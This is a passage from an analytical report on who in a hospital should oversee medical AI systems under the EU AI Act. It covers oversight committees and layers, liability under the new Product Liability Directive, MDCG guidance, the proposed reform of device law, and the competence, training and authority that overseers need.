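A ten-member committee that meets for two hours a month would use 240 hours of mostly senior staff time a year, not counting preparation. Because it meets only monthly, it also needs someone who can stop the system between meetings.

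A radiologist with a degree in data science could dismiss the circle, open the logs, find the doubling and suspend the software without having to persuade anyone. But a full-time employee is at work for only about a fifth of the hours in a year. Such a specialist may also have to review their own decisions, such as whether a threshold they chose was too low. A hospital that manages to hire one might do better to put them in charge of the technical team, where they can explain each profession's concerns to the other.

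Unlike a hospital, a vendor can see whether the same scanner is causing problems elsewhere. But the vendor also has a commercial reason to blame the scanner rather than its own AI system, and an independent service may not know that the hospital has bought a new scanner. Neither can take over the hospital's duties under Article 26(5), so someone at the hospital still has to read the vendor's warning and act on it.

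A hospital may also find it hard to judge how good an outside service is. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a paper by the head of a compliance consultancy, argues that outsiders can observe only procedure, such as whether a firm has assigned and trained people, and that this is a poor guide to whether those people could catch a fault. The paper argues that a promise to pay if things go wrong is better evidence. A hospital could ask for such a promise in the contract, though courts limit how far the payment may exceed the actual loss.

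Hospitals can combine these arrangements. A large one might have clinicians oversee individual cases, technical staff oversee the system, and a committee approve updates. A small clinic might rely on its doctor and pay for outside monitoring.

### Oversight in layers

The most developed account of how to combine them comes from Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar in Germany. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity, meaning that an organisation has to designate people for it and train them. They add that it often has to involve several people, and they distinguish three layers:

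- real-time oversight, in which someone corrects or overrides single outputs before they do harm;
- systemic oversight, in which people study many cases and change the system, the task or the way staff work;
- compliance oversight, in which people enforce legal and contractual duties.

Real-time oversight corresponds closely to case-level oversight, and systemic oversight to system-level oversight. The compliance layer goes further than Articles 14 and 26 because it includes regulators and accreditation bodies, which a hospital cannot appoint as its overseers.

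Overseers in each layer follow the same loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. If they find a risk they can't deal with, they pass it to another layer. The layers consist of roles rather than individuals, so in one shift the same radiologist can use the system, oversee it in real time and report a suspicious pattern to the systemic layer.

Gaube and colleagues illustrate this division of oversight with software that detects bleeding in head CT scans. The reporting radiologist notices a wrong output, judges that it endangers the patient, overrides it and corrects the report. Clinical safety officers use dashboards of such errors to look for patterns and consider the consequences for patients. A radiology governance committee can then limit the software to certain groups of patients. If the problem is serious enough, the clinical lead suspends the software for the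 affected uses, tells the hospital's digital team and reports the problem to the vendor.

In this example, people at the systemic layer review the figures weekly or monthly, and also after an incident or a software update. Besides diagnostic errors, they look for changes in the rate of alerts, clusters of IT complaints and unusually slow processing. Any of these can point to a fault, and a technician can spot them long before anyone knows which patients had a bleed. Some hospitals send their night scans to an outside company that may use different AI software, so a team that pools day and night results could unknowingly combine data from two products.

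The example is less clear about who can stop the software. In the description of the systemic layer, senior radiologists, heads of imaging, safety teams and system designers as a group have the authority to suspend it, but in the outline of the process, the clinical lead has that authority. A hospital that used only the description would not know which person to contact to have the software suspended.

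The framework includes a template for recording all this, which the researchers tried in paper exercises on hiring, air traffic control and insulin delivery, as well as radiology. The exercises show that people can fill in the template and that doing so exposes gaps, but they do not show that using it makes patients safer. Baum and Laux are among the framework's many contributors, so it does not independently confirm their views.

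The insulin example puts the patient in the real-time layer. The patient compares the pump's proposals with how they feel, and can accept a dose, replace it, check their blood sugar with a finger prick or turn the automation off. Clinicians study the records about every three months, and the manufacturer updates the software. This is realistic, but low blood sugar clouds thinking, so the patient is least able to oversee the pump when it has just given too much insulin.

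### Does the Act require a committee?

Some guidance goes further and treats a committee as part of the legal requirements. In *The EU AI Act*, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) illustrate ten compliance steps for healthcare facilities with a fictional cancer centre. The centre buys software to recommend treatment for advanced breast cancer at its tumour board, the meeting where specialists agree on each patient's treatment.

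| Step | What the invented centre does |
|---|---|
| 1. Establish governance | Sets up a committee led by the chief oncologist and a data scientist, with a lawyer and a patient advocate |
| 2. List and classify AI systems | Legal and IT leads check the vendor's certificate and documents |
| 3. Assess the impact on fundamental rights | The data protection officer checks how the system uses data, and the committee records that it may work less well for patients of Asian or African descent |
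| 4. Manage risks | A mixed team tracks how often the tumour board agrees with the software, and looks for drift |
| 5. Assess the technical documents | The data scientist reads them, and medical physicists and IT staff test the software on 100 past cases |
| 6. Train staff | Oncology staff practise on the software's successes and known failures |
| 7. Set up human oversight | The tumour board discusses every disagreement with the software, and a clinical lead for AI can turn its recommendations off |
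| 8. Inform patients | Consent forms and the website explain what the software does |
| 9. Register and report | Near misses go into regular reports, and urgent problems go straight to the vendor |
| 10. Keep monitoring | Staff compare predictions with patients' outcomes after six months |

In their discussion, Dennstädt and colleagues interpret the Act's human oversight mandate as requiring a new, integrated multidisciplinary committee, which they say most healthcare facilities lack. Elsewhere in the guide, however, they list the committee as best practice without citing an article of the Act, and they acknowledge that the Act does not explicitly prescribe a facility's internal structure.

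The AI Act does not require deployers to form an oversight committee. Article 26(2) tells them to assign oversight to "natural persons", and a committee is not a natural person, although its members are. A compulsory committee would also be hard to reconcile with the freedom to organise oversight that Article 26(3) gives deployers. Some deployers could not form one at all, such as a family doctor who works alone and uses an AI tool to read heart tracings.

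A better argument for the committee is that hardly anyone has all five abilities, so a hospital needs several people to comply. Those people need to talk to each other, but they don't need a committee to do it. A physicist and a head of radiology who can call each other directly might communicate better than twelve people who meet every quarter.

Hospitals should also check the guide's other legal claims before relying on them. Its August 2026 deadline for high-risk systems is out of date. It also presents the fundamental rights assessment in step 3 as compulsory for every high-risk system, but Article 27 requires it only for systems classed as high-risk under Annex III, which does not cover most medical devices.

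When staff report an odd recommendation, a senior physician logs it, and the committee reviews the log every month. Under the contract, the vendor has 48 hours to explain the cause of any urgent problem. When the vendor issues an update, the data scientist checks the new test results before the centre installs it. Although the committee leads oversight, one person can turn off the recommendations immediately, without waiting for its next meeting.

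Two of the centre's safeguards are weaker than they look because they rely on few cases. If the software is right in 90 of 100 past cases, the 95% margin of error is about six percentage points either way, so the test would reveal a severely faulty installation but could easily miss a modest loss of accuracy. The centre also wants to check accuracy separately for patients over 80. If only ten of the 100 are in that group, one more error lowers the group's measured accuracy by ten percentage points.

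The tumour board's rule has a different gap, because it requires doctors to discuss the software's reasoning only when they disagree with it. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that clinicians wrongly take an AI's agreement as confirmation in 5% to 30% of decisions, depending on how accurate the clinicians and the AI are. The centre tracks how often the software and the board agree, so it counts a shared mistake as a success. Only the comparison with patients' outcomes could reveal such a mistake.

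This oversight requires staff. In a study for the EU that Dennstädt and colleagues cite, only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for their duties under the Act.

### If several people oversee, who is responsible?

The main objection to dividing oversight is that it can leave nobody responsible. The radiologists may assume that the physicist would have noticed a fault, while the physicist assumes that the radiologists would have reported one. The committee then receives no reports and concludes that the system is working properly. Gaube and colleagues found this problem in their hiring example, where the template showed that two formally designated overseers might each leave the work to the other.

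A second overseer could add no protection if each person relaxes because the other is there. Suppose one overseer working alone catches 70% of faults. Two who work independently and just as hard would catch 91% (1 − 0.3 × 0.3). But if each relaxes and catches only 45%, the pair would catch about 70% (1 − 0.55 × 0.55), so the hospital would be paying a second person without catching more faults.

That calculation applies to two people looking for the same fault. A radiologist who checks marks on scans and a physicist who counts errors by scanner look for different faults, so neither has much reason to think that the other is doing their job. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a better argument against vague or duplicated roles than against dividing the work. The problem can still arise at the handover, if the physicist believes that sending an email was enough and the head of radiology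 believes that anything urgent would have come by phone. The hospital can deal with this by making one named person responsible for answering each warning by a set time. That person then has both the knowledge and the power to act, which Sterz and colleagues require of an effective overseer.

Appointing a single overseer wouldn't solve the problem either. If the hospital made the radiologist responsible for everything, the doubling would still go unnoticed.

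As the deployer, the hospital remains responsible for the duties in Article 26 however it divides the work among its staff. Dennstädt and colleagues note that breaches of the high-risk rules can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Some ethicists worry that naming the clinician as overseer makes them answer for faults they cannot see. Omeljančiuk and colleagues describe a "responsibility gap", in which clinicians rely on opaque algorithms they cannot verify, and it becomes unclear whether they or the developers are responsible for the result. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can become scapegoats for the failures of designers or organisations. Omeljančiuk and colleagues also think that refusing an accurate tool without good reason would be a professional failure, so clinicians can be blamed for refusing a tool as well as for using one.

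Their remedy is "meaningful human control", which has five requirements: clinical judgement comes first, nobody forces automation on clinicians, the system is traceable and explainable, patients know about it, and clinicians keep their authority. They argue that an AI system can't be morally responsible because it isn't conscious and can't respond to a suffering person.

Even if that is right, the responsibility need not fall on the clinician. It could also fall on a hospital that ignored a warning or a company that released a bad update. Giving clinicians more authority over each output also wouldn't help much with faults that show only across many scans.

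It would be fairer to hold people responsible for what they could reasonably have noticed and had the power to change. The radiologist would be responsible for dismissing a visible tumour, the physicist for not checking the figures, the head of radiology for ignoring the physicist's call, and the hospital for not giving anyone the figures. Applying this rule requires a division of oversight that specifies who should notice what.

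### What the new product liability law changes

Courts will not necessarily apply that rule, and they treat manufacturers differently from clinicians. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the European Parliament and Council's new *Liability for defective products* (2024), requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by their defective products, even if the manufacturer was not careless. The Directive explicitly covers software and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

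Suppose an update makes the lung software miss more tumours. The radiologist also overlooks one of them, and the patient's treatment starts a year late. The manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that the radiologist was there to catch such errors, because under Article 13(1) another person's act or omission does not lower its liability for a defect. It may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital afterwards, if national law allows it.

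The manufacturer also cannot protect itself by telling radiologists in the manual to check every result. According to the Directive's recitals, which explain its articles, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Under the recitals, some misuse also counts as foreseeable, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A court might well consider automation bias foreseeable too, given how much research there is on it.

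The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The software is defective if it didn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect. One missed tumour doesn't prove this, since every detection system misses some. A fall in sensitivity after an update would be much stronger evidence, and a hospital's technical team collects the figures that would show it.

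The Directive makes proof easier by requiring courts to presume certain facts, which the manufacturer can then try to rebut. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered, or if the patient shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if proof is excessively difficult, for instance because of technical complexity, and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. From August 2028, a design that breaches Article 14 of the AI Act could trigger the presumption about safety rules. Until then, a patient would have to rely on other safety rules, such as those for medical devices.

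The logs may matter as much as the presumptions. The disclosure rules bind the parties to the case, so if the patient sues only the manufacturer, whether the hospital must hand over its records depends on national law. A patient has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was liable. A hospital that deletes its logs after six months, the minimum under the AI Act, could destroy the evidence that the software was at fault, which would be its own radiologist's best defence.

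How a hospital divides oversight can also change who counts as the manufacturer. Retraining the software on local scans could be a "substantial modification", which could make the hospital liable as the manufacturer of the modified product. Adjusting a threshold within limits the vendor planned for is much less likely to count. A hospital that builds its own software could also be liable as a manufacturer, because the definition includes those who make products for their own use. So a hospital could face strict liability for in-house software that the AI Act's oversight duties don't cover.

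Patients who oversee their own devices risk receiving less compensation for an injury than patients whose clinicians oversee the devices. A radiologist's mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, but Article 13(2) lets a court reduce compensation when the injured person was also at fault. A patient who slept through a pump's alarm might therefore receive less than one whose nurse ignored it.

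The Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. Software already on the market stays under the 1985 rules unless a later update substantially modifies it, and those rules left it unclear whether software was a product. Member states must also write the Directive into national law by 9 December. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament. Until a country passes its law, patients there normally can't rely on the Directive itself in a claim against a private company.

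### Negligence claims against clinicians and hospitals

The Directive leaves national negligence and contract law in place, so the patient could sue the hospital as well, or instead. The EU had planned a separate AI Liability Directive to help claimants in such cases, but *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes that the Commission withdrew it in February 2025 and has proposed no successor.

National rules differ, but a patient claiming negligence usually has to show that the care fell below the standard of a competent professional and that this caused the harm. A court would judge the radiologist on whether a competent colleague would have seen the tumour on that scan. It would seldom consider whether the radiologist should have noticed a drop in the software's sensitivity, unless the hospital had given them that task.

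The wording of an oversight assignment can affect who is asked to explain a fault. If the hospital's records name the radiologist as overseer of "the system", a patient's lawyer can ask why the radiologist did nothing about a fault that had lasted for months. If the records say that the radiologist judges each scan and the physics department monitors performance over time, the lawyer would put that question to the physics department, which had the figures. The records wouldn't bind a court, but they would be evidence of what each person was supposed to do.

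In many countries, a hospital is liable for the negligence of its employees and can also be at fault for organising its work badly. A hospital that bought the software but never arranged for anyone to monitor it could be accused of bad organisation even if every radiologist had read every scan carefully.

Some countries require patients to prove less. Section 630h of the German Civil Code presumes an error when harm comes from a risk that the hospital could fully control, a rule that can apply to faulty equipment. It is unclear whether a hospital fully controls software whose errors it cannot predict. Sweden's patient insurance compensates people for many avoidable injuries without asking whether anyone was negligent, so a Swedish patient may not need to prove whether the radiologist or the physicist should have caught the fault.

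## What do official guidance and standards say so far?

EU guidance has so far concentrated on manufacturers. It explains what a device must allow its overseers to do, but not who in a hospital should oversee it. Germany's doctors have taken a firm position on that question. European lawmakers are negotiating a reform that could remove hospitals' oversight duty for medical devices before it applies.

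### The MDCG's three answers

Answers 17 to 19 in the June 2025 FAQ are the closest thing to an official EU text on overseeing medical AI. MDCG endorsed the FAQ together with the Artificial Intelligence Board, the committee of member states set up under the AI Act.

Answer 17, on usability engineering, concerns the people who use the device. That includes the radiologist who reads scans with the lung software, but not obviously a physicist who only studies its monthly figures.

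In answer 18, MDCG asks for built-in limits that the system cannot override and a design that lets people intervene in critical decisions. For example, the lung software might be unable to add a finding to a patient's report until someone has signed it off. The only supervisors MDCG mentions are healthcare professionals and institutions.

In Answer 19, which treats oversight as a form of risk management, MDCG warns against human intervention at critical moments of highly autonomous surgery. An example shows why.

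Suppose a surgical robot has to cut a small blood vessel and then seal it. The surgeon can safely stop the robot before the cut or after the seal, but stopping it in between would leave the patient bleeding. A better stop button would let the robot finish the seal first, which fits Article 14(4)(e)'s wording about halting a system in a safe state.

Locking the surgeon out can cause harm, because the robot may be sealing the wrong vessel and the surgeon can't stop it. Suppose, with invented figures, that in 10,000 operations surgeons would needlessly interrupt this step 20 times, and the robot would make 5 errors that a surgeon could have stopped. If each event injures one patient, the lock prevents 20 injuries and causes 5. If the robot made 40 such errors, the lock would do more harm than good. MDCG leaves this judgement to the manufacturer's risk assessment.

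The answers to questions 18 and 19 seem to conflict, since one favours intervention in critical decisions and the other restricts it in critical parts of surgery. They are compatible if the surgeon makes the decision before the locked step begins. But then the surgeon has to know which steps the robot will not interrupt and how long they last, which is knowledge about the software that surgical experience does not provide.

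The FAQ also covers devices that keep learning after installation. MDCG regards the manufacturer's monitoring as the key safeguard and expects users, deployers and notified bodies to be informed of updates as necessary. The FAQ does not specify who at the hospital should be informed. If only the IT department is told, radiologists will keep checking for the old version's mistakes.

MDCG wrote the FAQ mainly for manufacturers, notified bodies and authorities, which helps explain these gaps. It describes the FAQ as a first set of answers that it will keep updating.

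### The Commission's guidelines

The AI Act originally gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on which systems are high-risk. The Commission released its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation in May. The guidelines are not binding and deal only with classification.

A doctor's supervision does not take a medical device out of the high-risk group. The two conditions in Article 6(1) concern what the product is and whether an outside body must assess it, and neither depends on whether a human checks the output. The Act does exempt some systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, but that exemption is for the uses listed in Annex III.

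The European Commission also takes a strict view of disclaimers. If a company presents a general chatbot as suitable for almost any task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those that are feasible and foreseeable as part of the chatbot's intended purpose. Excluding them in one line of the terms of service would not change this if the advertising promoted the same uses.

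The European Commission says a deployer may take on the provider's obligations if it gives an AI system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A hospital that adapted a general chatbot to suggest diagnoses could therefore have to design the system for human oversight under Article 14, as well as appoint the overseer, unless the exemption for in-house devices applied.

None of this helps a hospital choose an overseer. The guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on the obligations of providers and deployers might help, but the European Commission still described them as future work in its May draft. The Commission was also preparing separate guidelines on how responsibilities pass along the supply chain.

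Guidance specific to medical devices may take longer still. MDCG plans to wait until the Commission has adopted its general guidelines before working out how the Act's data rules apply to devices. If it does the same for oversight, hospitals could have little time to use that guidance before August 2028.

### What standards can and cannot settle

Standards can matter more to manufacturers than guidelines. Once the Commission has published a reference to a European standard in the Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, though authorities can still challenge the system.

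JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is writing standards for the AI Act at the Commission's request. The request covers human oversight. MDCG also mentions the committee's work on data and bias, and the development of quality management standards.

Even a finished standard on human oversight would not answer the hospital's main question. Under Article 40 of the Act, the presumption of conformity for high-risk systems covers the requirements for the system itself, including Article 14, but not the deployer's duties in Article 26. A standard could require the lung software to show the rate of false marks for each scanner. Following it would protect the manufacturer, but it would not give the hospital a presumption that its physicist is competent to interpret that rate.

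The international counterpart, ISO/IEC 42105, is a project to develop guidance on human oversight of AI systems. An international standard does not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because European standards bodies would first have to adopt it and the Commission would have to publish its reference. A hospital could still choose to use ideas from ISO/IEC 42105.

### Doctors and the public

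The German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer, 2026) takes a much clearer position on who should oversee medical AI. It argues that doctors are responsible for the whole process of diagnosis and treatment, so they must be able to oversee all of it, including the parts where a machine learning system makes suggestions. It adds that they cannot delegate this task, "not even to an AI".

This fits Article 14 well for individual cases. The statement can also be read as allowing people other than doctors to watch for drift, and it would work badly for the system as a whole if only doctors could do so. A doctor can remain responsible for a patient's diagnosis while a physicist checks the software, just as a doctor relies on a laboratory to calibrate its equipment.

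The association also represents only one profession, while Article 26(2) does not specify which profession an overseer must belong to. A physiotherapist or midwife who uses a high-risk device in independent practice may be a suitable overseer.

The AI Act doesn't apply to hospitals in Great Britain, but their patients face the same problem. In September 2026, the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, published *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, which makes recommendations for a future regulatory framework. A hospital doctor and a general practitioner chaired the commission. It collected views through public dialogues, large surveys, a call for evidence and expert working groups.

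The chairs report in their foreword that patients, carers and the wider public consistently stressed human oversight and wanted accountability for AI to remain clear. One of the three chapters of recommendations is titled "system-wide responsibility and safe management", which suggests that responsibility extends beyond the individual clinician.

Public support for human oversight does not show who should do it. A patient who wants a human to check the software probably pictures a doctor looking at the scan, but would presumably also want somebody to notice if the software had been getting worse for a month.

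### Which law should govern medical AI?

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk rules apply directly to products in Section A. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products in Section B, and lawmakers rely on the product law to supply the rest. The MDR and IVDR are in Section A. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving them to Section B as part of a wider revision of device law meant to make assessments cheaper and faster.

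Osborne Clarke's *EU MDR and IVDR poised to remain main framework for medical AI* (2026) explains that, in place of the direct rules, the Commission could use its own acts to add AI requirements to device law. It would have to take some of the AI Act's provisions into account when doing so. Notified bodies that assess high-risk AI would need expertise in it, and device authorities would have to cooperate with the authorities that enforce the AI Act.

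Bundesärztekammer reproduces the draft wording of a new Article 5(8) MDR, which would require the Commission to consider the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act. That section includes Article 14. Under the draft, the Commission would not have to consider Article 26, which is in Section 3.

The Bundesärztekammer would prefer that lawmakers drop the move, or else write the high-risk requirements and Article 26 into the MDR. If they refuse both, it wants a stronger Article 5(8). The table compares current law with the proposal and this fallback.

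| Duty | Devices stay in Section A | Commission's proposal | Bundesärztekammer's fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer designs for oversight (Article 14) | Applies directly from August 2028 | Commission takes it into account when writing device rules | Commission adopts it in device rules |
| Hospital assigns competent overseers (Article 26(2)) | Applies directly from August 2028 | Falls away, with no obligation to replace it | Commission adopts an equivalent duty |
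| Hospital monitors, reports and suspends use (Article 26(5)) | Applies directly from August 2028 | Falls away, though manufacturers keep their own monitoring duties | Commission adopts an equivalent duty |

The Commission might also struggle to restore the hospital's duties if it wanted to. The draft would let it adapt the general safety and performance requirements for devices and add requirements for new risks or technologies. Those requirements apply to the device and bind its manufacturer, so the Commission probably couldn't use this power to tell a hospital whom to appoint. The Bundesärztekammer also points out that the MDR has no concept of a deployer.

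National law would fill part of the gap. A German ordinance, for example, already allows only people with the necessary training, or knowledge and experience, to operate medical devices. This covers the radiologist well enough but does much less to ensure that anyone checks the system for drift.

### The case for moving devices out

MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' association, wants lawmakers to put AI requirements into device law, arguing that this would avoid overlapping obligations while keeping safety and performance standards high. The German electrical industry association ZVEI fully supports the move to Section B. It argues in E-HEALTH-COM (2026) that the MDR would then describe the whole assessment procedure, which should prevent contradictions and double regulation.

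BVMed, the German manufacturers' association, similarly asks for the MDR to take precedence as the more specific law and for 24 more months of transition in its lobby register entry, *AI-Act für Medizinprodukte mit MDR verzahnen, MDR als lex specialis bestätigen* (2025). The 2026 amendments have since given device manufacturers 12 more months.

The AI Act and device law overlap in places. For instance, a manufacturer has to apply two definitions of a serious incident and may have to deal with two authorities about the same fault. But the AI Act already avoids some duplication. MDCG confirms that a manufacturer can keep a single set of technical documents and build the AI requirements into its existing quality management system, and that device law determines the assessment procedure. Osborne Clarke warns that scrutiny of AI could intensify under the proposal, depending on how notified bodies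 and the Commission apply it.

The argument about duplication is much stronger for Article 14 than for Article 26. Device law already requires manufacturers to design for safe use, so Article 14's design rules can overlap with it. But device law does not require a hospital to assign anyone to oversight, so removing Article 26 for medical devices would not remove a duplicate of an MDR rule.

Doctors already have to check their work and hospitals are already liable for bad organisation, so a supporter of the proposal could argue that hospitals don't need the duty. A radiologist would indeed reject a wrong mark with or without Article 26. But the hospital in the lung example had competent doctors and ordinary liability rules, and still nobody had arranged for the physicist's warning to reach the head of radiology. A duty to assign oversight before anything goes wrong addresses that failure more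 directly than a lawsuit afterwards.

### The case for keeping them in

The TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, warned on 3 December 2026 that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Some of these companies earn money from such checks as notified bodies, and MedTech Europe's members would save money if some of the checks were removed.

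In *Medizinprodukte*, a statement from 8 December, TÜV-Verband proposes lighter and cheaper testing for manufacturers with a proven record of quality and safety, instead of lower requirements for everyone. This would be a reasonable way to cut costs, but it concerns the assessment of products and companies. A notified body can test whether the lung software has a working off switch, but not whether the head of radiology at a particular hospital will answer the phone.

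The Bundesärztekammer supports the general aims of the device reform and itself called for a revision of the MDR in 2022. But it objects that the Commission would only have to take the AI Act's requirements "into account", which would leave room to lower them. It also argues that human oversight is so essential that it belongs in the regulation itself, which Parliament and Council decide on, and not only in acts that the Commission adopts later.

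Bundesärztekammer also expects legal uncertainty and weaker protection for patients if devices leave the high-risk rules before the replacement rules are ready, so it wants the move to wait until the new rules take effect. If the move took effect in 2029 and the new rules in 2031, for example, hospitals would have to appoint overseers for a year and would then have no such duty for two years. If the move came before August 2028, the gap would only prolong the present situation, in which the oversight duties don't yet apply to devices.

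The reform could also make it harder for patients to collect compensation. The Commission proposes deleting Article 10(16) MDR, which requires manufacturers to be able to pay for the injuries their defective devices cause. It would also delete Article 11(5), which makes a foreign manufacturer's EU representative jointly liable with the manufacturer. The Bundesärztekammer argues that if the law does less to prevent injuries, it should do more to compensate them.

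It cites the PIP breast implant scandal as a warning, because compulsory French insurance compensated patients in France but not those abroad. The new Product Liability Directive reduces this risk somewhat, since it can make an importer or representative liable when the manufacturer is outside the EU. But it doesn't require anyone to hold insurance, so a patient who won a case against a bankrupt software company might still get nothing.

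### Where Parliament and Council stand

Parliament and Council have already argued over how the AI Act should apply to products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, during the negotiations on the Act's 2026 amendments. SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* reports that in March, members of the European Parliament argued that the Act's obligations could be less strict for these products and that the Commission should close any gaps by updating the product laws. Parliament proposed moving all the product laws in Section A to Section B.

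The Council of the EU (2026) recorded in April that no member state supported "such a radical change in the regulatory architecture of the AI Act". The compromise that negotiators reached on 6 May left the position of medical devices under the Act unchanged. MedTech Europe concluded that the Council's position had prevailed and that revising the MDR and IVDR was now the critical way to address its concerns.

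That revision moved slowly at first. EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report* (2026) reports that in June the member states welcomed its aims, including simpler rules and more uniform practice among notified bodies, but needed to do more work before agreeing on a position.

Both institutions then acted within a week of each other. Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on 3 December, as Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reported that day. *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, says the committee's text largely keeps the Commission's proposal. This description and the TÜV-Verband's complaint about exemptions from the AI Act suggest that the committee accepted some version of the move.

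On 8 December, health ministers agreed on the Council's position, a compromise drafted by the Irish Presidency. Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026) reports that Luxembourg's health ministry expects the compromise to simplify the rules while keeping a high level of public health protection. The TÜV-Verband welcomed the progress but warned of lower safety requirements for AI. The Council may therefore have softened its line since April. Its refusal then covered all product sectors together, so it did not rule out a special arrangement for medical devices.

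These reactions show the direction of both positions but not how either would affect Article 26. A text could relax the design rules for manufacturers, which would answer most of the industry's complaint about duplication, and still keep the hospital's duty to assign overseers. Parliament and Council still have to agree on a common text, so a hospital can't yet know which duties it will have in August 2028.

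If they adopt the Commission's version and it takes effect before then, Article 26 may never apply to most medical AI. But Annex III separately lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk, and moving the device laws to Section B would not delete that entry. A hospital might then be legally required to appoint an overseer for its emergency triage software, but not for software that looks for tumours in scans.

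## What competence, training and authority should an overseer have?

If Article 26 still applies after the reform of device law, hospitals will have to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support. The Act defines none of these four conditions. "Necessary" presumably means necessary for the task, so the conditions will differ between a doctor who judges the system's output for one patient and an analyst who watches its error rate.

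### The four conditions on a ward and in a technical team

Suppose a hospital makes the on-call doctor responsible for judging its sepsis software's alerts and an IT analyst responsible for monitoring the software over time. The table gives one reading of what each would need.

| Condition | Doctor on call | Analyst | Evidence that it is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Can recognise sepsis without an alert and knows where the software tends to fail | Can tell a real change in the alert rate from chance | Results on cases or data with a known answer |
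| Training | Has practised on this software's typical mistakes | Knows what the logs record and which errors harm patients | A dated record that names the software version |
| Authority | Can reject any alert without asking or being punished | Can suspend the software, or reach someone who can | A written assignment and a drill |
| Support | Has time to examine the patient and disagree | Has working hours, logs and patients' outcomes | Staff rotas, and a report produced on request |

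Competence is the ability to do the task, and attending a course doesn't prove it. The Act lists training separately from competence, which it would have little reason to do if a certificate were enough. In *Beyond Automation*, Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) argue that meaningful oversight requires competence and independent judgement, not just the formal presence of a human. They organise a doctor's competence around four questions: what is true, what ought to be done, who the patient is as a person, and what the evidence means in this situation.

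These questions cover more than accuracy. An alert may correctly indicate that a dying patient has sepsis, but it is a poor reason to start intensive care if the patient has refused further treatment. The framework is a conceptual analysis that nobody has yet tested in practice, and it helps less with the analyst, whose work falls mostly under the question of what is true.

Training has to cover the particular system. A general course might explain automation bias, but the doctor also needs to know, for instance, that the software often misses older patients who have no fever. The analyst may need a few days on the ward to learn why a late alert can be as harmful as none. A training record should name the software version, because an update can change the mistakes the software typically makes. Even good training is weak evidence of competence, because physicians with 20 hours of training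 still followed wrong advice from a chatbot.

For the doctor, authority means being free to reject an alert. A hospital can unintentionally punish overrides if managers investigate every override that turned out to be wrong but never look at alerts that doctors wrongly followed. Doctors will then learn that agreeing with the software is safer for them. Reviewing a sample of both would be fairer. Ranking doctors by how often they override would be even worse than investigating only wrong overrides, since a low rate can mean either good software or an inattentive doctor.

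This pressure may grow as AI becomes routine. Tambone and colleagues use the term "professional exigibility" to analyse when an AI capability is so well established and accessible that others can reasonably expect professionals to consider it. A duty to consider such a system's output would not oblige a doctor to follow it, but a doctor who rejects it may have to explain why. A short note in the patient's record would usually be enough.

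The analyst needs the power to suspend the whole system, or a quick way to reach someone who has it. A signed document proves only that this arrangement formally exists. The hospital could test it by reporting an invented fault at three in the morning and timing how long it takes to reach someone who can switch the software off.

Time is probably the easiest kind of support to cut, because hospitals often buy AI to save it. Suppose a radiologist using the lung software needs 6 minutes per scan, so the hospital books 40 scans into a four-hour session. If the radiologist disagrees with the software on one scan in ten and needs 5 extra minutes each time, the session runs 20 minutes over. The radiologist then has to work late or disagree less often. Booking 36 scans would leave time for the disagreements.

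The analyst also needs the logs. If the software runs on the vendor's servers, the analyst may have no logs to analyse unless the contract gives the hospital access. The hospital can check this by asking the analyst for last month's alert rate on each ward. If getting it takes three weeks and two requests to the vendor, the analyst doesn't have the necessary support.

### Why AI literacy is not enough

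Sending all staff on an AI course would help a hospital meet Article 4, the Act's duty on AI literacy, but may not be enough to meet Article 26(2). Article 4 covers staff who work with any AI system, high-risk or not.

Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy as far as they could. Since July 2026, the amended article has required them only to take measures to support the development of AI literacy. They must still consider what their staff already know and the people they use the AI on. Under the new text, they need not guarantee any specific level of literacy for any individual (Osborne Clarke reproduces both versions).

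The European Union explains in the recitals to the amending regulation that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and created an extra burden, particularly for smaller ones. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply, and the Artificial Intelligence Board must recommend common objectives. AI Campus, a German learning platform that offers free courses on the subject, welcomes the change as pragmatic in *EU AI Act* (2026).

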